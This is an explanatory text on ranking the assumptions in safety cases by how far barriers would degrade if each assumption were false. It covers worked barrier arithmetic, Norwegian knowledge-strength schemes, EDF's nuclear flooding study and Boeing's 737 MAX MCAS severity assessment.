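No published scheme seems to grade assumptions directly by how much each would degrade the barriers if it were false. Several schemes come close but grade something else.

The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (1998) described how operators could use PRA results and engineering judgement about defence in depth to divide equipment into high and low safety significance. They could then relax quality controls on the less significant equipment. Operators were also supposed to identify the important assumptions behind the change, but the guide provided no scale for ranking them. *Prioritizing Diverse Observations or Issues from Safety Reviews at Nuclear Power Plants* (Vrbanić and Bašić, 2022) scores issues from safety reviews according to their possible effect on safety.

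Other methods concern the barriers or the argument as a whole. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) checks whether a plant's defences are comprehensive by linking the barriers to the safety functions that protect them, and those functions to the mechanisms that could threaten them. *The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases* discusses "Worth", a measure of the strength of each separate leg of the safety case for a nuclear pressure vessel.

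The simplest way to grade assumptions by their effect on barriers would be to count the barriers each one would disable. A constructed example shows how this count compares with calculated risk. An initiating event occurs 0.1 times a year. Three independent barriers, X, Y and Z, fail on demand with probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1, and harm occurs only if all three fail. The baseline frequency of harm is therefore 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years.

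The safety case makes three assumptions about these barriers. The table shows what happens if each is false while the other two are true.

| False assumption | Effect on barriers | Barriers lost | Frequency of harm per year | Risk compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| 1 | X does not work | 1 | 0.001 | 100 times |
| 2 | Neither Y nor Z works | 2 | 0.001 | 100 times |
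| 3 | Z's failure probability rises to 0.3 | 0 | 0.00003 | 3 times |

Assumption 2 ranks first by number of barriers lost, but ties with assumption 1 by calculated risk. The count gives every barrier equal weight, even though X fails in only one demand out of 100, which is also how often Y and Z fail together. Losing X is therefore as serious as losing both Y and Z.

The same figures show why analysts recalculate the whole model for a shared assumption. Y and Z each have a risk achievement worth of 10. Adding the two gives 20, but losing both barriers multiplies the risk by 100. Z's worth of 10 also overstates the effect of assumption 3, because Z would be weakened but not disabled if that assumption were false.

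A different importance measure could hide the order. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that would disappear if an element never failed. In this example it is 100% for each of the three barriers, because a single perfect barrier would prevent all harm. This may help an engineer decide what to improve, but it doesn't show which false assumption would do the most damage.

Counting barriers can still help break the tie. If assumption 2 is false, X is the only protection left, and a mistake about X could leave none. If assumption 1 is false and Y also turns out to be useless, Z still works nine times out of ten. An engineer who doubts the failure probabilities therefore has a good reason to check assumption 2 first.

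### Including likelihood

So far the example ignores how likely each assumption is to be false. Suppose the probabilities are 0.01 for assumption 1, 0.2 for assumption 2 and 0.5 for assumption 3. Multiplying each probability by the added frequency of harm if that assumption is false gives the expected added frequency.

| Assumption | Probability of being false | Added frequency if false, per year | Expected added frequency, per year |
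|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00099 | 0.0000099 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.00099 | 0.000198 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

Assumption 2 now clearly ranks first. Assumption 3 is now tied with assumption 1 because it is 50 times as likely to be false but has a consequence about 50 times smaller.

These probabilities are usually judgements, so it helps to check how large an error would change the order. Assumption 2 stays first unless its probability is about 0.01 instead of 0.2, a twentyfold error. But if the probability for assumption 1 is 0.02 instead of 0.01, assumption 1 counts twice as much as assumption 3. A team could reasonably disagree about a difference that small, so second place is uncertain even though first place is firm.

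The table also considers assumptions one at a time, so it leaves out the case where assumptions 1 and 2 are both false. In that case no barrier works, and harm follows every initiating event, once in ten years. If the two assumptions are independent, the probability that both are false is only 0.002, but this combination adds 0.0002 a year to the expected frequency of harm, about as much as assumption 2 adds by itself.

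With all the combinations included, the expected frequency of harm is about 0.00043 a year. Ensuring that assumption 2 holds would reduce this by about 0.00039, compared with about 0.00021 for assumption 1 and 0.000016 for assumption 3. Assumption 2 still ranks first, but assumption 1, which had appeared tied with assumption 3, is about 13 times as important as it.

Ranking by consequence alone makes most sense when the possible harm is very severe, or early in a design, when analysts have little basis for estimating probabilities, as at Hanford. It is also the safer way to decide which assumptions to set aside. If an assumption would make little difference even if it were false, analysts don't need to estimate how likely it is to be false, as long as they have also tested it in combination with others.

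The likelihood that an assumption is wrong becomes useful when several assumptions have similar consequences, or when a project has more serious assumptions than it can check soon. Estimates of this likelihood need support, such as early test results or a record of how often similar assumptions have proved wrong. A team that cannot defend a number can instead score the strength of the knowledge behind each assumption.

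A reasonable compromise is to screen assumptions by consequence first, then rank the remaining assumptions by likelihood. Analysts can also try a range of probabilities, because a precise figure matters little if the ranking stays the same throughout.

### What the calculation needs

Analysts need a list of the pathways to harm, because an assumption about a missing pathway gets no score. They also need to know how the barriers depend on one another. Suppose assumption 1 concerns a power supply, and Z uses the same supply as X. If the assumption is false, both barriers fail and only Y is left. The frequency of harm rises to 0.01 a year, 1,000 times the baseline, and assumption 1 moves from a tie to first place in the ranking by consequence.

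Finally, the calculation needs usable failure rates, which can be hard to obtain because serious failures are rare and there is often little data. Drouin and colleagues note that experts do not fully understand how some equipment fails, including digital control systems. A wrong failure rate can change the ranking. If X really fails in one demand out of ten, the baseline frequency of harm is 0.0001 a year. Losing X then multiplies the risk by only 10, while losing Y and Z still multiplies it by 100, so assumption 2 comes first.

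A cautious estimate can distort the order too. Suppose an analyst who has little information about Z assumes that it always fails. The calculated baseline is again 0.0001 a year, but losing X now multiplies it by 100, while losing Y and Z multiplies it by only 10 because the analyst has already counted Z as lost. Assumption 1 therefore ranks first, and assumption 3 appears to have no effect.

Drouin and colleagues warn that conservative assumptions in one part of a model can mask the importance of another in this way. The problem can be worse in a ranking that covers several hazards, because analysts often treat fires and external hazards more conservatively than ordinary equipment failures. A ranking needs realistic figures for every barrier, even though a cautious figure may be enough to show that a plant meets its safety limit.

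## An offshore lift and a flooded reactor: ranking by deviation, margin and knowledge

Reactor analysts can calculate how much a false assumption would add to the risk, but they usually have to judge how likely it is to be false. Some of these judgements rest on years of records and others on very little evidence. Risk researchers in Norway and France have developed ways to score that difference. With these methods, analysts estimate how far reality might depart from an assumption and how large a departure would change the decision, and they score how much they know about the matter.

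### Assumption deviation risk

Suppose a platform crane is to carry a 5-tonne container over gas piping at a height of 20 metres. A steel roof protects the piping and can absorb an impact of 1.2 megajoules. A dropped container would hit the roof with about 0.98 megajoules, so the roof should hold. The roof would fail if the container weighed more than about 6.1 tonnes, which is 22% above the assumed weight. The difference between the assumed and the true weight is the assumption deviation, and the 22% is the margin.

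A sensitivity analysis can show that a heavier container would break the roof, but not how likely the container is to be heavier. In 2013 Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, proposed treating the deviation from an assumption as a risk in itself, which he called assumption deviation risk. As Bani-Mustafa and colleagues describe it, an analyst considers deviations of several sizes, judges how likely each one is and what it would do, and then judges the strength of the knowledge behind those answers. For example, the analyst might judge that the container is unlikely to be 30% heavier than assumed but would break the roof if it were. That judgement deserves more trust if somebody weighed the container that morning than if the weight comes from an old packing list.

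Under criteria that Aven presented to the Norwegian offshore industry, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, and experts broadly agree and understand the phenomena well. Someone should also have examined the basis of the knowledge thoroughly. Aven's accompanying checklist covers whether a risk assessment has an overview of its assumptions and whether anyone has assessed the risk of deviations from them.

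### Six classes of assumption

*Strengthening quantitative risk assessments by systematic treatment of uncertain assumptions* (Berner and Flage, 2016) tested and adjusted a sorting scheme based on this idea, using a lifting operation in the oil and gas industry. Analysts judge three things about each assumption: how strongly they believe reality will deviate from it, how sensitive the calculated risk is to a deviation, and how strong their knowledge is. Each judgement has two levels, and the scheme groups the eight possible combinations into six classes.

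| Belief in deviation and sensitivity of the risk | Strong knowledge | Moderate or weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | I | II |
| One low, the other moderate or high | III | IV |
| Both moderate or high | V | VI |

The container's assumed weight would belong in class III if somebody had weighed the container and in class IV if the figure came from the packing list. In both cases, a large deviation from the assumed weight is unlikely but would matter.

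Assumptions are more critical further down the table or further to the right. A class II assumption has weaker support than a class III assumption, but it is either less likely to be wrong or less important if it is, so the table doesn't show which of the two to check first.

In *Creating risk management strategies based on uncertain assumptions*, Berner and Flage (2017) classified assumptions from a real risk assessment of a Norwegian terminal where ferries refuel with liquefied natural gas. The table shows six of these assumptions.

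| Assumption | Belief in deviation | Sensitivity | Knowledge | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does welding or other hot work during refuelling | Low | Low | Strong | I |
| People ignite leaked gas at a standard rate | Low | Low | Moderate or weak | II |
| Four people take part in refuelling | Low | Moderate or high | Strong | III |
| Sunlight during a leak is 100 watts per square metre | Moderate or high | Low | Strong | III |
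| Passengers, neighbours and others are present in the expected numbers | Low | Moderate or high | Moderate or weak | IV |
| It takes 90 seconds to detect and isolate a leak | Moderate or high | Moderate or high | Moderate or weak | VI |

Two assumptions are in class III, for opposite reasons. The number of people involved is unlikely to exceed four, because the manning plans are reliable, but the number of possible deaths depends directly on it. The assumed figure for sunlight is often wrong, since the midsummer sun at midday delivers about 13 times as much, but this has little effect on the risk.

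The class VI assumption concerns a barrier consisting of the gas detectors and the valve that shuts off a leak. Some stakeholders argued for a response time of 36 seconds, with 30 for detection and six for the valve. The analyst preferred 90 seconds and thought a much longer time was quite possible. If the gas leaked at a constant rate, a 300-second response would let out more than three times as much as a 90-second one.

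The terminal's assessment contained no class V assumptions. Analysts have little reason to fix a value at one number if they know how it varies and that it matters. For example, the terminal's analysts used weather statistics to cover the whole range of wind speeds and directions.

The class also determines how analysts should treat an assumption in the calculation. For class I, they can report the result and list the assumption as non-critical. For class II, they should also tell the decision-maker that the knowledge is weak. For classes III and IV, they should at least assess the deviation risk, and for class V they should replace the fixed value with a probability distribution. For class VI, they may know too little to choose a distribution, in which case they can calculate the risk over an interval, such as 36 to 300 seconds for the leak.

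Other schemes use fewer judgements. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), a set of rules for auditing mathematical models, recommends the closest scrutiny for assumptions with a weak basis and a strong influence on the conclusion. This is quicker because analysts don't have to estimate how likely a deviation is. But it would give low priority to a well-understood assumption, even if they had good reason to think it was false.

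NORSOK Z-013, the Norwegian offshore industry's main standard for risk assessment, now includes the three judgements. *Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap* (Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund, 2025) reports that the 2024 edition requires an assessment of how critical the assumptions are and proposes a method based on sensitivity, the probability of deviation and strength of knowledge. The 2010 edition required companies to document assumptions and test how sensitive the results were to them, but included very little about uncertainty.

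### The flooding study

Bani-Mustafa and colleagues applied a more numerical method to a risk model of flooding at a nuclear plant. The French electricity company EDF built the model, and its experts supplied the judgements. The method extends one from Khorsandi and Aven's *Incorporating assumption deviation risk in quantitative risk assessments* (2017), which used an offshore installation as its example. That paper examined how large a deviation from an assumption would violate a safety objective. The extended method also covers conservative assumptions and choices between alternatives, and combines the results into one grade.

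EDF's full model contains thousands of basic events. The study used a reduced version with ten basic events in five minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that lead to the accident. The reduced version reproduces about 68% of the calculated flooding risk, so the study did not grade assumptions that affect only the other 32%.

The method has nine steps.

1. List the assumptions and label each one optimistic, best-judgement or conservative.
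2. Identify the probabilities in the model that each assumption affects.
3. Ask experts how likely it is that the assumption deviates from reality. Up to 20% counts as level 1, above 20% and up to 30% as level 2, and anything higher as level 3.
4. Ask them how large they believe the deviation is. The formula is D = (believed true value − assumed value) ÷ assumed value. D is positive if reality is more dangerous than the assumption and negative if it is safer.
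5. Score the strength of knowledge from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) on five criteria and take a weighted average. An average up to 1.6 counts as weak, one up to 2.3 as moderate and anything higher as strong.
6. State the decision, which is either to compare the risk with a safety limit or to compare two alternatives.
7. Set the level of risk at which the decision would change. This is either the safety limit or the risk of the other alternative.
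8. Calculate the margin, the percentage by which the affected probabilities can all rise before the risk reaches that level.
9. Follow a decision diagram to a grade.

Grade 1 means very critical, grade 2 not very critical and grade 3 not critical. The diagrams combine the likelihood of a deviation and the strength of knowledge with the margin minus D. A negative difference means the experts believe the assumption is wrong by more than the decision can tolerate.

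An assumption can be almost certainly false and still get grade 3. In one of the study's illustrations, experts are 90% sure that a best-judgement assumption deviates from reality. They estimate the deviation at 20%, but the margin is 60% and their knowledge is strong, so they have good reason to think the error does not affect the decision.

### Two assumptions traced through the method

Floods carry debris that can clog a plant's water intake. EDF's model assumed that nobody could predict the clogging or filter the debris out. The experts considered this very conservative because rivers usually rise gradually, operators can clean the filters, and operators had once noticed a clog and dealt with it. The experts put the likelihood of deviation at 70%, which is level 3, and D at −50%, meaning they believed the true probability was half the assumed one.

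The table shows how they scored their knowledge.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the phenomena | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Agreement among peers | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Expertise of the experts | 0.16 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Realism of the assumptions | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Reliable data | 0.13 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.29 |

A total of 1.29 counts as weak knowledge. The assumption affects two basic events, the loss of component cooling and the common-cause failure of all the auxiliary feedwater pumps. Their probabilities could rise by 26.40% before the risk reached the limit. The margin minus D is therefore 26.40 − (−50), or 76.40 percentage points. The experts believed the plant was well within the limit, but their knowledge was too weak to support grade 3, so the assumption received grade 2.

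The model also made the best-judgement assumption that once water rose above the flood barriers, it would enter the building and fill it. The experts put the likelihood of deviation at 40%, again level 3, and D at +30%. Their knowledge was moderate. The assumption affects nine of the ten basic events, including failures of the cooling system, feedwater pumps and diesel generators, so it is a shared assumption. Its margin was 20.38%. Subtracting D from this leaves −9.62 percentage points, and the assumption received grade 1.

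Here are the results for all ten assumptions. For assumption 3, the clogging assumption just described, the study's summary lists D as −90% instead of −50%, but this does not change the assumption's grade.

| | Assumption | Type | Likelihood of deviation | D | Margin | Knowledge | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure to close the isolating valves disables all emergency feedwater | Conservative | 95% | −90% | Unlimited | Weak | 2 |
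| 2 | A flood always brings clogging | Best judgement | 30% | +90% | 35.11% | Moderate | 1 |
| 3 | Nobody can predict clogging or filter out the debris | Conservative | 70% | −90% | 26.40% | Weak | 2 |
| 4 | Clogging disables component cooling | Best judgement | 5% | +5% | 26.40% | Strong | 3 |
| 5 | Past records show how often extreme floods occur | Best judgement | 50% | +50% | 24.22% | Strong | 1 |
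| 6 | Equipment fails once water reaches its base | Conservative | 90% | −70% | 20.38% | Weak | 2 |
| 7 | Water above the flood barriers fills the building | Best judgement | 40% | +30% | 20.38% | Moderate | 1 |
| 8 | One reactor unit gets no help from the other | Conservative | 20% | −30% | 869.95% | Weak | 2 |
| 9 | Statistical models can predict river floods | Optimistic | 40% | +30% | 24.22% | Moderate | 1 |
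| 10 | After a flood warning, a failure to shut down is no more likely than usual | Best judgement | 5% | +5% | 24.22% | Strong | 3 |

Strong knowledge does not always lead to a better grade. Assumption 5 got grade 1 despite a high knowledge score, because the score measures how strong the experts' grounds are for thinking that the assumption deviates. In this case, they had good grounds for believing it was wrong by more than the margin.

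The grades only reduce the number of assumptions that need more analysis from ten to eight. Four have grade 1, and the four with grade 2 also need more analysis because a project can rely on a grade 2 assumption only if all the others have grade 3. Analysts could order the four grade 1 assumptions by how far D exceeds the margin. Assumption 2 would come first at about 55 percentage points, followed by assumptions 5 at 26, 7 at 10 and 9 at 6.

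### What to do about a critical assumption

Checking a critical assumption may take years or be impossible before the work starts. For such cases, Berner and Flage (2017) borrow from assumption-based planning, a method the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), Dewar, Builder and colleagues trace the method to an exercise in planning army doctrine up to 30 years ahead. The army had been extrapolating trends, which works poorly when the future is very uncertain.

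Planners start by looking for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes to the plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail during the plan's lifetime. Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses a dinner for two as an example. The assumption that the other person will be available is always load-bearing. It can be very vulnerable for a first date but is fairly secure for a spouse's birthday.

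Berner and Flage adapted the method's measures to risk assessment. The examples come from the ferry terminal.

- A **signpost** is a warning sign that an assumption is becoming less secure. For the 90-second response to a leak, the signpost is an emergency exercise or valve test that takes longer.
- A **shaping action** helps to keep the assumption true. The terminal can require designers and suppliers to meet the 90 seconds.
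- A **hedging action** prepares for the assumption's failure. The terminal can instruct the refuelling staff in advance to send away anyone beyond the planned four.
- A **contingency action** follows once the deviation has occurred. Staff stop refuelling until the extra people have left.

Shaping actions resemble preventive barriers, and hedging and contingency actions resemble mitigative ones. But all three guard against the failure of an assumption rather than against an accident.

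The class determines which measures come first. For class I, it is enough to confirm that the knowledge is as strong as the analysts thought. Class II calls for a signpost, because weak knowledge leaves more room for surprises even when nobody expects a deviation. Classes V and VI call for shaping, hedging and contingency actions.

In *Managing assumptions in climate risk assessments using assumption-based planning*, Eisinger, Hafver and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a published study that maps flood risk in Bergen, Norway. They found 23 relevant assumptions in the study and scored the strength of knowledge behind each. They rated the risk from ten as low, from seven as medium and from six as high. One high-risk assumption was that 60 mm of rain in an hour represents a 100-year storm, with the sewers carrying away 20 mm and the rest running over the surface. The team proposed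 monitoring rainfall and sewer capacity as a signpost, and also suggested stricter rules for vulnerable objects in the lowest parts of the city.

The team had no access to the models behind the map, so it could not assess sensitivity. The ratings therefore show which assumptions have weak support, but not which ones would change the map most if they were false. The scoring rules, which cover four criteria, also overlap and leave gaps. An assumption with one low and three medium scores fits the rules for both medium and high risk, while one with two low and two high scores fits none of the three risk levels.

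A signpost may also depend on the assumption it is meant to monitor. One high-risk assumption in Bergen was that government agencies and others would carry out climate adaptation adequately. Eisinger and colleagues point out that if the people responsible may not be objective, nobody can count on them to act on a signpost either.

There is little evidence on how well assumption-based planning works. Dewar and colleagues accepted that nothing done in the short term could prove that the method works, and suggested judging it by whether planners find it useful. In his later book, Dewar recalls telling a manufacturer in late 2000 that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn, so it was not fully prepared, though the fall was not a complete surprise. Such anecdotes suggest the method can reveal overlooked assumptions, but they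 do not show how many accidents or losses it prevents.

### How easily the grades change

In the flooding study, small changes in the experts' judgements could have changed a grade. If they had put D for assumption 7 at 20% instead of 30%, it would have been just within the margin of 20.38%, and the assumption would have fitted the description of grade 2. For assumption 3, one more point for understanding the phenomena would have raised the knowledge score from 1.29 (weak) to 1.71 (moderate), while one more point for data would have raised it only to 1.42. The increases differ because the criteria have different weights, which are also judgements, derived from the experts' comparisons of the five criteria.

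The cut-offs add to the problem. Likelihoods of 20% and 21% fall into different levels, while 31% and 100% fall into the same one.

The safety limit also matters a great deal. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues set theirs artificially, at about 1.6 in 100 million. Actual limits for core melt are roughly 600 to 6,000 times as high, but they cover the whole plant, while the reduced model covers part of one hazard. The loss of component cooling, which assumption 2 affects, appears in all five cut sets, so the risk rises in proportion to its probability. If the limit had been 50% higher, the margin would have grown from 35% to about 103%, and the believed deviation of 90% would not have crossed the limit.

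At least two of the published figures are hard to explain. Assumption 2 already treats clogging as certain, so the real probability of clogging cannot be 90% higher. The experts may have meant a different quantity, such as the probability that clogging disables the cooling, but the study gives only the final scores for this assumption.

The other puzzle is the margin for assumptions 5, 9 and 10, which affect the flood event. This event appears in only one cut set in the published model, so raising its probability by a given percentage cannot add more risk than raising the probability of losing component cooling by the same percentage. The flood event's margin should therefore be at least 35.11%, but the study gives 24.22%. With the larger margin, assumption 9 would stay within the limit and no longer qualify for grade 1.

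The method is still useful despite these problems, which anyone can find because the study publishes its inputs. A bare list of critical assumptions would have hidden them. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues note that their diagrams make grading more consistent and transparent, but also mechanical. It is sensible to record the margin and D next to each grade, and to check whether a plausible change in either would change the grade.

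The method also examines one assumption at a time, so it can miss errors that are each within their margins but together cross the limit. When a reactor loses grid power, for example, repairs could take longer than assumed and the batteries could run out sooner.

### Assumptions without a number

The flooding method covers only assumptions that change a number in the model. It leaves out assumptions about the model's structure, such as which events it contains and how they combine. Suppose water could enter a building through a cable duct below the top of the flood barriers, and the model did not include this route. The assumption that no such route exists could matter more than any of the ten in the study, because the water would bypass the barriers, but the method cannot grade it.

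Analysts can sometimes test a structural assumption by building a second version of the model and comparing the results. If they cannot, they should list the assumption separately and have someone judge which barriers it could bypass. An ungraded assumption should not rank last merely because nobody could calculate its margin.

Hidden assumptions are even harder to deal with. Flage and Askeland (2020), in *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments*, point out that a probability judgement can contain tacit assumptions, such as a belief about how a system works. For example, an engineer who estimates that a valve will fail once in 100 demands may be assuming that it is tested monthly. The register would then show the estimate without that assumption.

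Langdalen, Abrahamsen and Abrahamsen (2020), in *A new framework to identify and assess hidden assumptions*, warn that overlooked assumptions can create false confidence in a risk assessment, and that this danger grows with the complexity of the situation. Knowledge scores are also affected, because a team with good evidence for every assumption on its list may score its knowledge as strong even though the list is incomplete. Langdalen and colleagues propose systematically examining the whole system to find the missing assumptions.

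Dewar recommends showing the list to people who did not write the plan and telling them that it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of. This invites them to add any missing ones that seem obvious. Periodic reviews should also cover plans that seem to be working, because their original assumptions can become hidden in routine procedures.

*A practical approach for evaluating the strength of knowledge* (Bani-Mustafa, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) combines scores for assumptions, data and understanding into one score for a whole risk model, and applies this method to a plant's models of flooding and of internal events. Such a score can help when comparing the two hazards, but because it is a weighted average, it can hide one weak assumption among many strong ones.

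### Why a limit on total risk can miss a lost barrier

The flooding method measures an assumption's importance by whether the total risk crosses a limit. This suits deciding whether a whole plant is safe enough, but it can hide serious damage to a single barrier. Assumption 8 affects only one basic event, the failure of a diesel generator that the reactor units share. The assumption's margin of 869.95% means the generator could become 9.7 times as likely to fail before the total risk reached the limit. If the generator's failure probability in the model is above about 10%, it could fail every time and the plant would still be within the limit.

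The generator has so little effect on the total because it appears in only one cut set, together with four other failures. The calculation may be correct, but it relies on the estimates for those failures. If one of those estimates is too optimistic, the generator may be needed more often than calculated.

A margin can be misleading, as barriers X, Y and Z from the reactor example show. Together they keep the frequency of harm at 0.00001 a year. Suppose the limit is 0.0002 a year and a false assumption means that Y never works. The frequency rises to 0.0001 a year, half the limit. Y's probability of failure cannot exceed 1, so no error about Y alone can take the plant over the limit. The assumption therefore has an unlimited margin, even though its failure would remove a whole barrier. If Z also never worked, the frequency would be five times the limit.

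A ranking meant to protect barriers therefore needs a second test for each barrier. Khorsandi and Aven already treat assumptions about barrier effectiveness as a separate level, alongside assumptions about the system itself and the analysis of consequences. Analysts could check whether each barrier would still meet its own requirement if the assumption were false, and count the independent barriers that would be left. Suppose Z's probability of failure on demand must not exceed 0.2. A false assumption that raised it to 0.3 would then count as critical, although the total risk would stay well below the limit.

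## The Boeing 737 MAX: a severity rating that rested on an assumption about pilots

Most of the barriers in the earlier cases were equipment, but on the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, the main barrier against one flight-control fault was the crew. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and counter it at once. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died.

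### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked.

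MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor showed an angle of attack above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds. To stop MCAS permanently, the pilots had to use two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

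The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. A false high reading from that sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in March 2016, a year before the aircraft's certification, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6.

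### How Boeing graded the fault

Aircraft manufacturers grade each possible failure by severity. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly engineers must analyse it. The table summarises the current grades from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft designs. The frequency limits go back to the certification of Concorde.

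| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency | Usual analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About once in 1,000 flight hours | Review of the design and installation |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or significantly smaller safety margins | About once in 100,000 flight hours | Often qualitative |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About once in 10 million flight hours | Detailed safety analysis |
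| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single failure | Detailed safety analysis |

Boeing rated the severity of an unwanted MCAS movement to its full limit during normal flight as major. It explained to the NTSB that pilots would readily notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the controls becoming heavier, and could return to level flight with the control column or the trim switches. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure for it.

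Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for the flight controls of all its models, and these assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. After the 2016 redesign, Boeing's pilots reassessed the fault in a simulator and left its severity class unchanged.

### Four seconds and ten seconds

Under FAA guidance, manufacturers could assume that pilots would respond to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds, and Boeing applied this assumption to MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by an international team of regulators, concluded that the guidance on pilots' recognition and reaction times needed updating. The House committee quotes the team as also finding that no studies supported those times, and that pilots in real accidents may take much longer.

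In November 2012 a Boeing engineer reported on simulator tests of a runaway stabiliser during a wind-up turn, a tightening turn used in flight testing. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the outcome catastrophic. According to Boeing's later documents, a pilot who reacted this slowly could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

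The engineer asked colleagues whether "hazardous" was the right grade for this manoeuvre, or whether they should "step up to catastrophic" because some pilots would be too slow. Boeing kept the lower grade. It repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and barely changed the wording after the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about the result, although Boeing was not required to do so. The aircraft's former chief project engineer said he learned of it only while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020.

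The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harshly critical of Boeing, but its reaction times come from Boeing's own records. The tests show that the severity rating could depend on how fast the pilot reacted. However, the sample was tiny and a wind-up turn is not routine flight, so the tests cannot show that a ten-second delay during an ordinary climb would be fatal. The outcome became catastrophic at some reaction time above four seconds, and more simulator runs could have narrowed down that threshold at modest cost.

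The hazardous grade for the turn also depended on training pilots to recognise the runaway. Yet within hours of approving the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Most pilots therefore did not know MCAS existed, though they knew the general procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Similarly, the Hanford project reduced a structural margin that had made an unverified earthquake assumption acceptable.

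### What the crews faced

In its simulator tests for the safety assessment, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating what might have caused this. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls become heavier and noticed the nose drop. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

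The NTSB compared three flights on which this happened. The first was the Lion Air aircraft's flight before its crash, with a different crew. The pilots countered several nose-down movements before the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again. The crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight.

On the accident flight, the Lion Air crew used the trim switches to counter MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes. Their last few corrections were too small, and the aircraft crashed.

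The first MCAS movement on the Ethiopian Airlines flight lasted nine seconds. The captain began to trim the nose up about three seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it began, though he may have been pulling on the column before that. The crew then appear to have turned off the stabilizer trim motor with the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The motor appears to have been on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS made another nose-down movement, and the aircraft dived.

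The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each flight and that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. Neither accident crew responded to the alerts and heavy controls by immediately starting the runaway stabiliser procedure. Boeing had not assessed how several simultaneous alerts might affect a crew's choice of procedure.

A single sensor failure thus activated MCAS and weakened the barrier against it, the pilots' response, by giving them several other problems to diagnose. Testing only how they responded to a moving stabiliser could not reveal this, much as testing the gauge and the switch separately at Buncefield could not reveal a weakness they shared.

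Boeing's engineers had nearly identified the problem. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When another asked about faulty readings in June 2016, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in the accidents. Participants in a meeting that month concluded that no redesign was necessary. According to the minutes, a false reading would also affect other systems, including the stick shaker, and MCAS was small in comparison. The participants had noticed that other warnings would accompany the fault, but they treated this as a reason to worry less about MCAS.

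### How the severity grade protected the assumption

Boeing's reasoning was circular:

1. If MCAS pushed the nose down without cause, the pilots were the barrier between that fault and a crash.
2. Boeing assumed that this barrier would work.
3. On that assumption, the fault would give the crew more work but would not cause a crash, so Boeing classed it as major.
4. A major fault does not require the redundancy or the depth of analysis that a catastrophic one does. Boeing could therefore rely on one sensor, and its assessment did not have to trace everything that a failure of this sensor would do in the cockpit.
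5. Tracing those effects was the check most likely to show that the assumption about pilots was wrong.

The class definitions make this easy to miss. A fault is "hazardous" if it overloads the crew so much that nobody can rely on them. An engineer who chooses "major" has therefore judged that the crew will cope, even if the assessment never lists this as an assumption to check.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not adequately reviewed, updated or validated its design assumptions as MCAS changed. A higher severity rating would have required a different design and given engineers a stronger reason to look for the problem, though they might still have missed it.

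### Grading the fault with the assumption set to false

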